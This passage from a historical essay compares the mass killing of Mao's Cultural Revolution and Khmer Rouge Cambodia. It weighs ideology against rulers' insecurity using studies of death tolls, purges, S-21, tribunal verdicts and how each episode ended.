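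Evidence from Daoxian, which the journalist Tan Hecheng collected over decades, suggests that officials did more than ignore the killings. An article from the Pulitzer Center describes the murders as the result of explicit orders from regional party officials. Su's point still holds in a weaker form, because an order from a county or commune is not a policy of the central state. The army eventually sent troops into Daoxian and the killing there died down, which suggests that Beijing did not want it to continue.

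### Guangxi and Inner Mongolia

Walder disagrees with Su about Guangxi, where party investigators later counted 82,868 dead. In his later book *Civil War in Guangxi*, he used the investigators' secret reports to argue that the village killings were mostly a by-product of a counterinsurgency campaign. Two alliances were fighting for the region. Wei Guoqing, the region's leader, and the local army command backed one. The other, the April 22 faction, held parts of the cities and had seized weapons bound for Vietnam. On 3 July 1968 Beijing condemned the attacks on railways and arms shipments and demanded that they stop. Wei's side took this as permission to destroy its opponents and mobilised the rural militia from the top down.

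The dates fit Walder's account well. In Binyang County the killing reached every commune on 24 July, three weeks after Beijing's notice, and 3,681 people died. The county's new revolutionary committee, led by an army officer, organised the killing. But most of the people the militia killed in the villages were not rebels, and suppressing an insurgency does not require killing landlords' children. Walder explains why the militia acted, but Su is more convincing on why it killed those particular people. The Hunan killings of 1967 fit Su's account better, because no comparable campaign from above was under way.

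The purge in Inner Mongolia combined a class campaign with an ethnic one. The region borders what was then Soviet-allied Mongolia, and its Mongol leader, Ulanhu, had lost power in 1966. From early 1968 Teng Haiqing, the general who had replaced him, hunted for a secret separatist party. A party of the same name had existed in the 1920s and again in the 1940s, but his investigators had imagined the conspiracy they were looking for. They tortured people into confessing membership and naming other members, so the list of supposed members kept growing. Officials later acknowledged that 346,000 people had been persecuted, most of them Mongols. Walder cites an official death toll of 16,222, and other estimates are several times higher. Mao stopped the campaign in May 1969, saying that it had gone too far.

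### Whose motives?

Most of the violence came too late to protect Mao. Liu lost his power in August 1966, and more than nine tenths of the deaths came after 1966. Mao was safe from revolt in 1965. He may have believed a coup was possible, as the troops around Beijing suggest, but the danger passed within weeks. He also didn't act as if he expected a foreign attack, since he let his own administration collapse while American aircraft were bombing North Vietnam.

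The damage to the regime supports the same conclusion. Mao had ruled through the party apparatus for seventeen years, and he let rebels wreck it in three months. A ruler who cared only about staying in office would hardly have taken that risk to finish off colleagues who had already given in. But when radicals in Beijing called for a similar purge of the army in the summer of 1967, Mao had several of them arrested. He was willing to sacrifice the party for his idea of the revolution, but he protected the army, on which his own safety depended.

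The victims' identities are strong evidence against the view that rivalry among top leaders caused the later killing. Van der Maat's theory holds that a leader may attack harmless people to expose his rivals' supporters, but it applies only if the violence weakens a rival. In Guangxi, the violence strengthened Wei, who was already in charge, and many of the dead were farmers unknown in Beijing. The purge in Inner Mongolia came after Ulanhu had already fallen.

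Many of the killers were protecting their own positions, not Mao's. The revolutionary committees were new, their members had often been fighting one another, and defeated rebels still lived in every town. A campaign against hidden enemies let the committees break up the opposition and show superiors that they were reliable. The Tufts study emphasises this kind of competition inside factories, schools and villages, along with the leaders' encouragement of violence and the momentum of the violence itself. Mao was fairly secure, but he had produced thousands of insecure rulers below him, and their fear probably explains more of the deaths than his did. Factional fighters killed for similar reasons, and some villagers killed for property or old grudges.

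The deaths still resulted from Mao's ideas and decisions. He taught that there were hidden enemies, removed the police, and then gave soldiers power over whole provinces. He learned what was happening and responded inconsistently. In 1966 he wanted the disorder to continue. In May 1968 he circulated a report from a Beijing printing works as a model for the Cleansing of the Class Ranks, and later that year he told officials to narrow its targets and avoid forced confessions. By then a large share of the victims had died. His order to stop the persecution in Inner Mongolia shows that such orders could work, but it came after more than a year of torture.

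In January 1970 Mao approved the directive that opened the campaign against counterrevolutionaries. China and the Soviet Union had fought on their border the year before, and the directive warned that enemies at home were counting on a foreign war. The leadership had reasoned similarly in October 1950, but by 1970 the Nationalists had no realistic hope of returning, and the organised rebels had been gone for more than a year.

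## Democratic Kampuchea: the plan, the killing and the regime's fears, 1975–1979

In March 1970, two months after Mao approved that directive, General Lon Nol overthrew Cambodia's head of state, Prince Norodom Sihanouk. The coup rescued a tiny communist party, which arrests had cut to about 800 active members by 1960. Its leader since 1963 was Saloth Sar, a former schoolteacher who later called himself Pol Pot. From exile in Beijing, Sihanouk urged Cambodians to join the communists, his old enemies, against Lon Nol, and Vietnamese communist troops trained the recruits. Dy (2007), in *A History of Democratic Kampuchea (1975-1979)*, a text written for Cambodian schools, puts the Khmer Rouge army at about 3,000 soldiers in 1970 and more than 40,000 in 1973. American bombing in support of Lon Nol delayed the Khmer Rouge victory but drove more villagers to join them.

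The leaders were killing fellow communists before taking power. More than a thousand party members had fled to Vietnam in the 1950s, and some came back after the coup to help. By 1973 the leadership was having the returnees secretly murdered because it wanted a party free of Vietnamese influence.

Khmer Rouge troops took Phnom Penh on 17 April 1975 and within hours were ordering everyone to leave. About two million people set out on foot, more than half of them refugees from the war. Soldiers told them that American planes were about to bomb the city and that they could return in two or three days. Ieng Sary, who ran foreign affairs, later said the new government had no transport to bring food into the cities. Pol Pot said in 1977 that the aim had been to break up an enemy spy organisation. *Kampuchea-China Economic Relations as Indicated by Official Democratic Kampuchea Records* (Heder and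 Pheana, 2026) quotes a radio broadcast that gave another reason, praising the evacuees as a new labour force for the rainy season.

Phnom Penh really was short of food, because it had depended on American rice. But the Khmer Rouge also emptied Battambang, a town in the country's best rice land, and they never let people go home. According to Dy, most historians think the leaders regarded cities as evil and wanted a nation of peasants and workers. Dispersing the townspeople made them much harder to organise against the new rulers, so Pol Pot's explanation cannot be dismissed.

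### Base people and new people

The Khmer Rouge had begun collectivising farming in their own territory in 1973, and after the victory they extended the system to the whole country almost at once, whereas China's communists had taken seven years. They shut the banks, blowing up or wrecking some, and abolished money, markets and private property, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum. Workers received food rations instead of wages. The government closed the schools, turned pagodas and mosques into stores or prisons, and made monks give up their robes and work. It also banned private cooking. By 1977 a typical cooperative held about 1,000 families, who ate in a communal hall.

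Few Cambodians knew who was giving these orders. The leaders called themselves Angkar, "the Organisation", and did not admit until September 1977 that a communist party existed. The January 1976 constitution created an elected assembly, which met once. Sihanouk had returned as a figurehead, but by the spring of 1976 he was under house arrest.

A family's status depended most on where it had been living on 17 April 1975. Those already under Khmer Rouge rule became "base people". Base people with no relatives who had served Lon Nol had full rights, including the right to become chief of a cooperative. The rest were candidates. Everyone from the towns became "new people", with no rights. Survivors remember cadres telling them that keeping them was no gain and losing them was no loss. Like the Chinese class label, this status covered whole families, but it was an even cruder guide to wealth or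 loyalty. Many new people were poor peasants who had gone to the towns to escape the fighting.

### Three tonnes per hectare

In August 1975 Khieu Samphan, soon to be head of state, promised enough food within a year or two and a surplus for export, according to Country Studies' *The Economy under the Khmer Rouge, 1975-79*. Early in 1976 the party hastily wrote a Four-Year Plan for 1977 to 1980. It set a target of three tonnes of rice per hectare on average, and six to seven tonnes on the best land, with increases every year. Cambodian farmers had averaged little more than one tonne before the war, which had since killed many of their draught animals. The leaders called the programme a "super great leap forward", adding "super" to Mao's phrase.

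Cooperatives were to divide each harvest into food, seed, a reserve and a surplus. The state would sell the surplus, the largest share, abroad to pay for machinery and ammunition. Everyone was entitled to 312 kilograms a year for food. This almost certainly means paddy, or unmilled rice, since it equals thirteen of the 24-kilogram baskets in which Cambodian farmers measured paddy. Dy describes it as rice, but Heder and Pheana warn that English sources often confuse the two. Party documents assumed that milling left 60 per cent of the weight, though the true share may have been nearer 50. At 60 per cent, the promised ration was about half a kilogram of rice a day, or some 1,850 calories, roughly what Meng and colleagues thought an average person in China needed for heavy work.

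Suppose a cooperative of 1,000 people farms 250 hectares. At the target yield it grows 750 tonnes of paddy, eats 312, keeps 88 for seed and reserves, and must deliver 350 to the state. The table compares this with two years of worse harvests. In the second column the cooperative still delivers all 350 tonnes, and in the third its chief persuades his superiors to accept half.

| | Target met | Full delivery | Half delivery |
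|---|---|---|---|
| Yield (tonnes of paddy per hectare) | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Harvest (tonnes) | 750 | 500 | 375 |
| Seed and reserves (tonnes) | 88 | 88 | 88 |
| Delivered to the state (tonnes) | 350 | 350 | 175 |
| Paddy left per person (kg a year) | 312 | 62 | 112 |
| Milled rice per person (grams a day) | 510 | 100 | 180 |

A yield of two tonnes would have been a great success by pre-war standards, yet the people who grew it would have starved. Dy writes that most Cambodians received less than half a milk can of rice a day, or at most about 125 grams, usually as watery porridge. In China much of the damage came from local officials exaggerating harvests, whereas in Cambodia the leaders themselves set an impossible figure before planting began.

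Hungry people had few ways to feed themselves. *Justice and Starvation in Cambodia* describes a village where cadres searched the houses every three days for rice and cooking pots. A woman who went fishing told Dy's colleagues that her unit chief had threatened her with execution.

Cambodia's exports to China meanwhile rose from $4.2 million in 1976 to $12.3 million in 1977 and $22 million in 1978, according to Chinese trade statistics published by Heder and Pheana. These figures cover all goods, and the researchers have found no breakdown that separates out rice. But Cambodia had little else to sell, and the growth came in years of severe hunger. The exports still paid for less than a quarter of what China sent between 1975 and 1978, some of which was probably free aid. The leaders hid this dependence, even from ordinary party members, because they claimed the country had become self-reliant.

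The leaders could not easily admit that the harvest target was wrong. They believed that the peasants were free, the land was ample and the party's policy was correct, so they blamed poor harvests on ill will. In 1976 Ieng Thirith, the minister of social affairs, toured the Northwest and found people sick and homeless, working in the open fields. She later told the American journalist Elizabeth Becker that enemy agents must have got into the party's ranks. A report to party leaders that December also blamed hidden enemies, who it said starved and overworked the people while seeming to obey orders. The leaders thus knew about the hunger but left the targets in place.

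This reasoning trapped local officials. An official who delivered too little rice looked like a saboteur, and so did one who delivered enough but whose people then starved. In Ta Pun, a commune in Battambang province where the target was five tonnes, the leadership killed officials for being too lenient. Their successors feared being killed too and demanded even more, according to survivors interviewed in Jacobs (2019), *Organizing the Revolutionary State*.

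### Soldiers, townspeople and minorities

The Khmer Rouge began killing Lon Nol's men at once. Their radio had announced that they would execute senior officials and commanders, and in Phnom Penh they soon executed the prime minister, Long Boret, along with hundreds of others. In Pursat province soldiers called officers and officials to a meeting, drove them to Tuol Po Chrey and shot at least 250. Later the cadres searched among the new people for those who had hidden their past. One evening in Kandal province they invited a former governor to "study". He never came back, and a neighbour warned his children to be careful what they said.

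New people who had never held office also died in great numbers, more often from hunger and disease than by execution. The historian Ben Kiernan estimated that 29 per cent of the new people died, against 16 per cent of the base people. But there were more base people, and by his figures they made up nearly half of the dead. The regime was causing mass death among the peasants it claimed to serve, much as China's government had during the Great Leap.

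The Cham, a Muslim minority, suffered more than the Khmer majority. Kiernan put their losses at about 90,000 out of 250,000. When the authorities suppressed their religion in 1975, villagers on the island of Koh Phal and nearby rose up, and troops crushed the revolt. The government then scattered many of the survivors among Khmer villages. San Teimnah, a Cham woman, told Dy's colleagues that cadres had made her raise pigs and stopped feeding her when she refused to eat pork. Large-scale killing of Cham followed in 1977 and 1978. Investigating judges later brought charges at the Extraordinary Chambers in the Courts of Cambodia (ECCC), a tribunal set up with United Nations support. An extract from those charges, *Treatment of the Cham*, cites evidence that a member of the party's Central Committee took part in the killing in person, alongside district secretaries and units sent by the leadership.

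In 1975 the Khmer Rouge expelled about 150,000 Vietnamese, most of those living in the country. About 20,000 stayed, many of them married to Khmers, and Kiernan estimates that almost none were still alive in 1979. Most of the killings took place in 1977 and 1978, after fighting with Vietnam had begun, although these families posed no military danger.

### S-21

The party's own members were the main victims of S-21, a secret prison in a former high school in Phnom Penh. Its head, a former mathematics teacher known as Duch, reported directly to the top leaders. The ECCC, which convicted him in 2010, found that at least 12,272 people had died there. Fewer than twenty prisoners were alive there when the regime fell.

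All prisoners had to write confessions that told their life stories, explained when they had joined the CIA, the KGB or the Vietnamese, often more than one of them, and named their accomplices. Interrogators tortured them until satisfied with the story. In 1977, the interrogator of Hu Nim, the minister of information, wrote to Duch that he had whipped Hu Nim and forced water into him. Duch's staff typed up the confessions and sent them to the leadership, which used the names to choose whom to arrest next.

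Interrogation under torture could not clear anybody. As in the Inner Mongolian purge of 1968, each arrest produced more suspects. The confessions are therefore almost worthless as proof of plots, but they are good evidence of what the leaders feared.

Some of this fear concerned soldiers. According to the biographer Philip Short, in *Stalins mikrober*, Pol Pot had long been suspicious of Chan Chakrey, a division commander from the East. In the autumn of 1975 Pol Pot moved him to a desk at the general staff in Phnom Penh, where he could no longer command troops, and after grenades went off in the capital in the spring of 1976, Pol Pot sidelined him completely. Chakrey was soon sent to S-21. Koy Thuon, the former head of the North Zone, held the less powerful post of minister of commerce before his arrest.

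The leadership then purged one region after another. The party had divided Cambodia into six zones, and of the six first secretaries Dy lists, five were dead by the end of 1978. Only Ta Mok of the Southwest was still in power, and his cadres moved into other zones to replace the people arrested there.

### The purge of the Eastern Zone

The East, along the Vietnamese border, was the last zone to be purged. Conditions there had been somewhat better than elsewhere, and its secretary, So Phim, had belonged to the communist leadership since the 1950s. In late 1977 Vietnamese troops pushed deep into the zone in response to Cambodian raids, then withdrew, taking hundreds of Cambodian civilians with them. Pol Pot and his colleagues decided that the zone's cadres must be helping the enemy.

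The leaders began by summoning eastern officers and officials to meetings and arresting them. In May 1978 troops from other zones attacked So Phim's headquarters, and he killed himself to avoid capture. Some eastern units fought back. From June to September the government's soldiers massacred both rebels and villagers. They deported many others westward, where cadres killed a large number. The leaders suspected easterners of having "Khmer bodies with Vietnamese minds". Dy estimates that as many as 100,000 people died in battle or were executed, and other estimates are higher.

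No good evidence has come to light that So Phim was planning a revolt, so arrests on this scale do not look like a sensible precaution. His zone had sent its divisions to help take Phnom Penh, and its leaders had mostly obeyed for three years. Its soldiers rebelled once it was clear that obeying would not save them.

### How many died, and how

Cambodia took no census between 1962 and 1998, so its death toll is harder to estimate than China's. Most researchers asked a sample of survivors which of their relatives had died, then applied the proportion to the whole population. Kiernan estimated 1.67 million deaths from interviews with about 500 families. Such estimates depend on who was available to interview. Families in which everyone died go unreported, and relatives can report the same death twice. The estimates also depend on the size of the 1975 population, which nobody had counted.

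Heuveline (2015), in *The boundaries of genocide*, tried to measure the uncertainty itself. He projected the population forward from the 1962 census to April 1975 and backward from the 1998 census to January 1979. The difference between the two populations, after allowing for births, migration and normal deaths, is the number of excess deaths:

Excess deaths = population in 1975 − population in 1979 + births − expected deaths + net immigration

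Each of these quantities is uncertain, so he gave 47 inputs, such as the birth rate during the civil war, a range of plausible values instead of a single one. He then ran the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn at random from those ranges. The middle result was 1.9 million excess deaths, or 21 per cent of everyone who lived under the regime, including children born during it. In 95 per cent of the runs the total lay between 1.2 million and 2.76 million.

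| Estimate | Excess deaths (millions) | Violent deaths (millions) | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Vickery (1984) | 0.74 | | Population totals |
| Kiernan (1996) | 1.67 | | About 500 family interviews |
| Marek Sliwinski (1995) | 1.84–1.87 | | About 1,260 interviews |
| ECCC's demographic experts | 1.75–2.2 | 0.8–1.3 | Review of earlier surveys and estimates |
| Heuveline | 1.9 (1.2–2.76) | 1.09 (0.73–1.46) | 10,000 simulations |
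| Cambodian government after 1979 | 3.3 | | Count of reported deaths |

The Phnom Penh Post's *KRT releases demographic survey results* reports the figures from the court's experts, which agree well with Heuveline's, partly because both relied on some of the same sources. The highest and lowest estimates are very probably wrong. In Heuveline's simulations, fewer than 1 per cent of the totals were below one million and fewer than 1 per cent above three million. The Cambodian government had added up the deaths that people reported without removing duplicates.

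Violent deaths made up a little over half of Heuveline's total. He separated them from other deaths by comparing the ages and sexes of the dead with the pattern in populations suffering severe hunger and disease. Starvation does not kill mainly young men, but more than 80 per cent of the excess deaths that this pattern could not explain were male. He set non-violent deaths as high as the data allowed, so he may have undercounted the killings of women. His figure for violent deaths also includes soldiers killed in battle, so it is not a count of executions.

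Interviews generally give a lower share of deaths from execution. An earlier article in the Phnom Penh Post reports estimates of 30 to 50 per cent, and suggests that if the lower figure was right, the number of bodies in the mass graves might support a toll close to the government's 3.3 million. But survivors often didn't know what had happened to relatives whom cadres led away, and not everyone in a mass grave was executed. Heuveline's simulations also make a toll that high very unlikely. A reasonable estimate is that about half of the dead, perhaps a million people, died by violence. In the Great Leap famine the share was less than a tenth, even on Dikötter's estimate.

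### What the court decided

Pol Pot died in 1998, before the tribunal convicted Duch, Khieu Samphan and Pol Pot's deputy, Nuon Chea. The tribunal cost more than $300 million, according to the United States Institute of Peace. In 2018 the tribunal found Nuon Chea and Khieu Samphan guilty of genocide, crimes against humanity and grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions, and sentenced them to life imprisonment (ECCC, 2018). Both were already serving life sentences from an earlier trial.

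The genocide verdicts were narrower than many Cambodians expected, because the Genocide Convention leaves out political groups and most of the dead were Khmers who died at the hands of other Khmers. During the trial, IRIN's *Did the Khmer Rouge commit genocide?* (2015) pointed out that the legal definition differed from the popular view. The judges convicted Nuon Chea of genocide against the Cham and the Vietnamese, but Khieu Samphan only of genocide against the Vietnamese. Nuon Chea died before the court could hear his appeal, and it rejected Khieu Samphan's in 2022.

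ECCC's *Summary of Judgement* (2018) sets out the prosecution's charge that the leaders shared a plan to carry out a rapid socialist revolution through a "great leap forward" and to defend the party against its enemies by whatever means necessary. Its five policies included the forced movement of people, the cooperatives and the killing of enemies. The judges accepted that the plan had existed. They did not have to decide which purpose mattered more, because the leaders were guilty either way.

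The appeal in the earlier trial is more helpful on degrees of intent. Cambodia Tribunal Monitor's *Supreme Court Chamber Upholds Life Sentence, Reverses Conviction in Part* reports that the appeal judges overturned some of the convictions in 2016. They upheld the convictions for murder during the evacuation of Phnom Penh, because the leaders had accepted that people would die, but not those for extermination, which requires an intention to kill on a massive scale. They also overturned the convictions for the massacre at Tuol Po Chrey, because the evidence did not prove that the leadership already had a policy of killing Lon Nol's soldiers there.

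### Central control or local variety?

Historians have argued over a similar uncertainty since the early 1980s. Vickery, who had interviewed refugees in Thailand, thought Western accounts generalised from the worst places. Many of the refugees who told their stories were educated townspeople who had been sent to the Northwest. In other regions he found villages with enough to eat and few executions before 1977. He thought that peasants' hatred of the towns drove the leaders along, and that the revolution's character depended heavily on who ran each zone.

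Kiernan replied that regional variation mattered less than the direction of change. In his account, the group around Pol Pot steadily took power from the zones by arresting their leaders and bringing in outsiders it trusted. He also traced racial hostility to this group, because killings of Vietnamese and Cham spread as its control did. By 1978 few mild districts were left.

Vickery's description fits the first two years better than the last two. His death toll was much too low, but that does not refute his observation that conditions varied. But peasant anger does not easily explain why conditions worsened after 1976 or why so many peasants and cadres died. The uniform targets and the fate of the zone secretaries support Kiernan's account.

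Jacobs compared communes within zones, using interviews from sixteen months of fieldwork. Ta Pun, where the leadership killed the lenient officials, is 25 miles from Kanteu Piir, in the same district. In Ta Pun, men and women lived apart in forest shelters, a few old women looked after all the children, and the commune had to grow two extra rice crops a year. People in Kanteu Piir chose their own leaders, lived at home with their families and ate from their own gardens. Kanteu Piir's land was hilly and poor, so the authorities did not impose the same quotas, but they still jailed or executed people there who had ties to the old regime.

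Since the same zone and district leaders were responsible for both communes, their personalities cannot account for the difference. Jacobs argues that the party's ideology determined which policies were available, and that the state's interest in rice and security determined where it enforced them most harshly. She also thinks that breaking up families killed people, because relatives had always shared food in bad years. Two communes can only illustrate this theory, and her informants were recalling events from about forty years earlier. But the pattern matches the one that Meng and colleagues found in China, where people living on good rice land were at greater risk. Much of the local variety that Vickery noticed may have come from the central plan itself, which bore most heavily on places that had more for the state to take.

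### Which killings came before the danger?

Pol Pot was less secure than Mao had been in 1958 or 1966. He had nothing to fear from Lon Nol's side, whose army had dissolved. But five separate zone forces had won the war, and their commanders owed their positions to their own troops as much as to him. In July 1975 the leadership put the best divisions under a general staff in Phnom Penh, although the zones kept some forces. Van der Maat, who argues that rivalry at the top drove the violence, starts from this weakness. Pol Pot also faced a much stronger neighbour in Vietnam, whose army had just won its own war. The two countries clashed over islands in May 1975, but Short writes that a year later their negotiators met in Phnom Penh to prepare a border treaty. The talks failed, and serious fighting began in 1977.

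The largest early decisions came before these dangers became serious. The Khmer Rouge emptied the towns, executed Lon Nol's officials and set up the cooperatives where hunger was worst in 1975 and 1976, when no organised opponent could have overthrown them. Fear of the defeated side may explain why they killed its officers, but it hardly explains why they took rice from people too weak to rebel, or banned them from fishing. The leaders could have reduced the export surplus without giving any rival an advantage, but exports grew after they had learned of the hunger.

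The government suppressed the Cham in 1975 after a real revolt, but it had provoked that revolt by attacking their religion. The purges of cadres look more like self-protection, at least in Pol Pot's mind. They began with men who commanded soldiers or ran a region, and he moved several of them to posts where they were less dangerous to him before arresting them. Such care suggests that he was thinking of his own position. Yet by 1977 the arrests were removing experienced officers and administrators during a border war in which Cambodia had started much of the fighting by raiding Vietnamese villages.

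The attack on the Eastern Zone made the danger worse. Thousands of easterners escaped to Vietnam, including Heng Samrin, a division commander who later headed the government that Vietnam installed in Phnom Penh in January 1979.

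## What ended each episode

A foreign army ended Khmer Rouge rule, but nobody overthrew Mao. He called off the Great Leap himself, and most of the killing in the Cultural Revolution was over years before he died. What made each ruler stop and what he still refused to give up are further evidence of what he wanted.

### Economic need: the retreat from the Leap, 1960–1962

By late spring 1960 the food shortage had reached the people the state fed first. The historians Teiwes and Sun write that grain ran severely short in Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin and the areas where China was developing nuclear weapons. Zhou Enlai responded by asking Zeng Xisheng, the party chief of Anhui, to send grain out of his province, which had the highest death rate in the country that year.

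Policy changed in the autumn of 1960, after reports from Xinyang reached Mao. On 3 November the leadership sent the provinces a twelve-article emergency directive that told communes to return what they had seized and allowed each family a small private plot, but kept the canteens. On 8 December the Chinese Communist Party's *Directive of the CCP CC on the serious situation in certain regions* (1960) addressed conditions in parts of Shandong, Henan, Gansu and Guizhou. Liu and Wen, in *Revisiting the Causes of China's Great Leap Famine after 50 Years*, report that Mao still thought two thirds of the country was doing well.

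The leaders also began to buy grain abroad. Mitcham, in a thesis based on Western archives, credits this change mainly to Chen Yun, Zhou Enlai and Li Xiannian, the finance minister. China had been exporting about 1.5 million tons a year more than it imported. The CIA's *Communist China's Imports of Grain* reports that by May 1963 China had bought some 17 million tons, mostly from Canada and Australia, including about 15 million for its own use. Over three years, those 15 million tons would feed some 24 million people at the ration of 17.5 kilograms a month. Most of it probably went to the cities, which allowed the state to take less from the villages. The Soviet Union offered another million tons of wheat, Liu and Wen note, but China turned it down.

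Mao gave up the canteens last. Commune rules drafted in March 1961 still included them. That spring he sent senior colleagues and his own secretaries to look at villages. One secretary, Hu Qiaomu, reported from Shaoshan, Mao's birthplace, that cooking, growing vegetables and cutting firewood for the canteens took up between a third and a half of the workforce. In June the revised rules let peasants decide whether to keep their canteens, and most soon closed.

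Liu and Wen argue that these closures ended the famine because families who cooked for themselves wasted less food, lost less to dishonest officials, and could add food from their own plots. Their best evidence is a comparison of two of the worst-hit provinces. Anhui closed its canteens early in 1961, while Sichuan's party chief, Li Jingquan, kept canteens open until 1962.

| Deaths per thousand people | 1957 | 1960 | 1961 | 1962 |
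|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anhui | 9.1 | 68.6 | 8.1 | 8.2 |
| Sichuan | about 12.1 | 54.0 | 29.4 | 14.6 |

Anhui made many other changes at the same time, which makes the contrast harder to interpret. Zeng gave back private plots and, with Mao's approval, let households farm their own share of the collective fields. A 73-year-old man had impressed him by clearing wasteland with his sick son and a single shovel, and harvesting 1,650 kilograms of grain. By October 1961 households were responsible for 84 per cent of Anhui's sown land. The province's reported death rate for 1961 is also lower than before the famine, which suggests that officials missed many deaths or that the weakest people had already died.

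The state cut its share of the harvest from 36 per cent in 1960 to 27 per cent in 1961, and this probably mattered at least as much as the canteens. Liu and Wen think the canteens must have been decisive because the famine ended when villagers had the least grain. But the harvest and procurement figures they cite imply that the villages kept more grain in 1961 than in 1960, about 107 million tonnes compared with 92 million, before any grain the state sold back to them.

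The party kept the communes but made them smaller and moved most decisions to lower levels. From 1962 each production team, usually twenty or thirty households, shared out its own harvest. Farm output grew by 9.6 per cent a year between 1961 and 1966, according to Country Studies' *Readjustment and Recovery*, though from a very low starting point.

The leadership addressed responsibility for the disaster at the Seven Thousand Cadres Conference, which ran from 11 January to 7 February 1962. Liu Shaoqi admitted that the Central Committee was primarily responsible for some of the errors. Deng reminded the delegates of this but told them that no party's central committee could be free from mistakes. On 30 January, in *Talk At An Enlarged Working Conference Convened By The Central Committee* (1962), Mao called himself the person primarily responsible. He complained that many districts had never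 received his admission of mistakes from the previous June. Local officials fared worse. *Dealing with Responsibility for the Great Leap Famine* (2010) reports that the authorities made scapegoats of thousands of them and punished them under the law.

Nobody could have forced Mao to accept the retreat. The army was loyal, and no colleague proposed to replace him. He gave way because his own plans needed grain that starving villages could no longer deliver to the steel mills, the nuclear programme and the cities. It probably also helped that he had asked for the bad news he received in 1961, whereas Peng Dehuai had offered his at Lushan without being asked.

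Mao kept the chairmanship, the communes, the state's grain purchases and the verdict on Peng, and he decided how far the retreat could go. In May 1962, according to Asia Sentinel's *China's Great Famine and its impact on Chinese Politics* (2012), he asked for a less uniformly bleak picture of the economy, but Liu stressed the difficulties anyway. By the autumn Mao had turned the party against household farming, and in September he told the Central Committee that class struggle would continue throughout the socialist period. Household farming had helped to feed Anhui and did not threaten the party's rule, so he seems to have opposed it out of conviction, although his opposition also hurt colleagues who had supported it. Four years later, in *Talk At The Central Work Conference* (1966), Mao said that he had been in the "second line" and had left daily business to others, and that "independent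 kingdoms" had grown up as a result.

### Mao's orders and Mao's death: the Cultural Revolution

Mao stopped the Red Guards himself. On 27 July 1968 he sent about 30,000 workers, accompanied by soldiers, to end the fighting at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and students killed five of them. He summoned the Red Guard leaders before dawn the next day and told them they had let him down. Over the following months the army and the revolutionary committees broke up the Red Guard organisations, and in December Mao called on educated young people to go and learn from the peasants. The government moved millions of them to the countryside.

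Other leaders had tried to stop the movement much earlier. In February 1967 several marshals and vice-premiers sharply criticised it at meetings in Beijing. The Chinese Communist Party's *Resolution on Certain Questions in the History of our Party* (1981) records that Mao's side labelled their protest an "adverse current" and repressed them.

The authorities' own purges, which outlasted the Red Guards, have no clear end date. Deaths in Walder's data fell after early 1970, but the data end in December 1971, so the later decline is less well documented.

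Lin Biao, named in the party constitution as Mao's successor, died on 13 September 1971 when his plane crashed in Mongolia as he fled China. The party accused him of attempting a coup. Historians generally accept that his son discussed killing Mao, but they disagree about how much Lin knew. The plot was more serious than anything Liu Shaoqi had been involved in. Mao purged Lin's associates in the high command, but no wave of mass killing followed. This counts against the theory that rivalry at the top drives mass violence, though van der Maat could reply that Lin's death left no strong rival to expose.

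While Mao lived, other leaders could soften the Cultural Revolution but not end it. Zhou Enlai used Lin's fall to steer policy away from the radicals. In 1972 he proposed a campaign against the extreme left, but Mao insisted that the danger came from the extreme right. Mao let Deng Xiaoping run the government in 1975, then turned on him when Deng began to undo the Cultural Revolution systematically. In April 1976 crowds gathered in Tiananmen Square to mourn Zhou, who had died in January, and to denounce the radicals around Jiang Qing, Mao's wife. The authorities cleared the square and dismissed Deng.

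Mao died on 9 September 1976. On 6 October his successor, Hua Guofeng, working with Marshal Ye Jianying, arrested Jiang Qing and three of her allies, known as the "Gang of Four". Mao's death ended the Cultural Revolution, but the mass killing had stopped about five years earlier.

In its official verdict, a resolution of June 1981, the Chinese Communist Party assigned Mao "chief responsibility" for the Cultural Revolution and concluded that "it was we and not the enemy at all who were thrown into disorder". But it ranked his merits above his errors and treated Lin Biao and Jiang Qing as criminals who had exploited those errors. On the Leap, it referred to "serious losses" without mentioning a famine, and blamed natural calamities and the Soviet government as well as its own mistakes. Because the new leaders wanted to reject Mao's later policies without discrediting the party he had led, the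 resolution is better evidence of which policies they had abandoned than of what had happened under Mao.

### Foreign force: the fall of the Khmer Rouge

By late 1978 nothing inside Cambodia was slowing the violence. Chinese aid covered much of what the government could not pay for, so hunger in the villages put less pressure on the leaders than it had on Mao. The leaders had also killed most of the senior figures who might have argued for a retreat.

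Vietnam invaded Cambodia on 25 December 1978 with about 150,000 troops and a much smaller force of Cambodian exiles and defectors. It invaded mainly because of the border war, in which Khmer Rouge raids had killed thousands of Vietnamese villagers, rather than because of the regime's treatment of Cambodians. The Khmer Rouge army, which had lost many commanders in the purges, collapsed within two weeks. Vietnamese troops entered Phnom Penh on 7 January 1979, and Pol Pot escaped towards the Thai border.

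In most of the country, the mass killing ended when the regime fell, but hunger continued through 1979 as people left the cooperatives to go home and the war disrupted farming. The Khmer Rouge fought on from the border into the 1990s. With Chinese and Western support, they kept Cambodia's seat at the United Nations for several years, so other governments had not united to stop them. Vietnam invaded because Pol Pot had attacked it, and a regime that left its stronger neighbours alone might have survived much longer.

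Popular revolt did not end the deaths in any of the three episodes. The Khmer Rouge crushed the uprisings of the Cham and the Eastern Zone, and the Chinese army put down the unrest of 1960. In its 1981 resolution, the Chinese Communist Party credited the protesters of April 1976 with building public support for the arrests that October, but the new leaders had an obvious interest in presenting a palace coup as the people's will. Chinese peasants constrained Mao mainly because he needed their grain, and advanced AI might free another ruler from that kind of dependence.

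### The same party without the plan: China after 1978

In December 1978, a Central Committee meeting dropped the slogan "Take class struggle as the key link" and made economic modernisation the party's main task. The party then abolished most of the old class labels, cleared Liu Shaoqi's name and enacted the People's Republic's first criminal code. By the early 1980s, households were farming the land again and the communes were disappearing. The Communist Party kept sole control, and mass death on the scale of the Mao years did not return.

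This appears to support the view that ideology caused the deaths, because the new rulers were about as secure as Mao had been but had given up his plan. They were still willing to use force on private life. From 1980 the party limited most couples to one child, and officials enforced the rule with forced abortions and sterilisations. But the party no longer treated millions of families as hereditary enemies.

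On the night of 3–4 June 1989, the party defended its rule by sending soldiers to clear protesters from Tiananmen Square. They shot their way through Beijing, killing at least several hundred people and possibly more than two thousand. The South China Morning Post's *Cultural Revolution was catastrophe and Mao was responsible* reports that the party has since reaffirmed its official verdict on the crackdown. The death toll was tiny compared with that of the Mao years, which fits Caplan's claim that keeping power requires little violence. But the executions of 1950–51, which also defended the party's rule, killed far more people.

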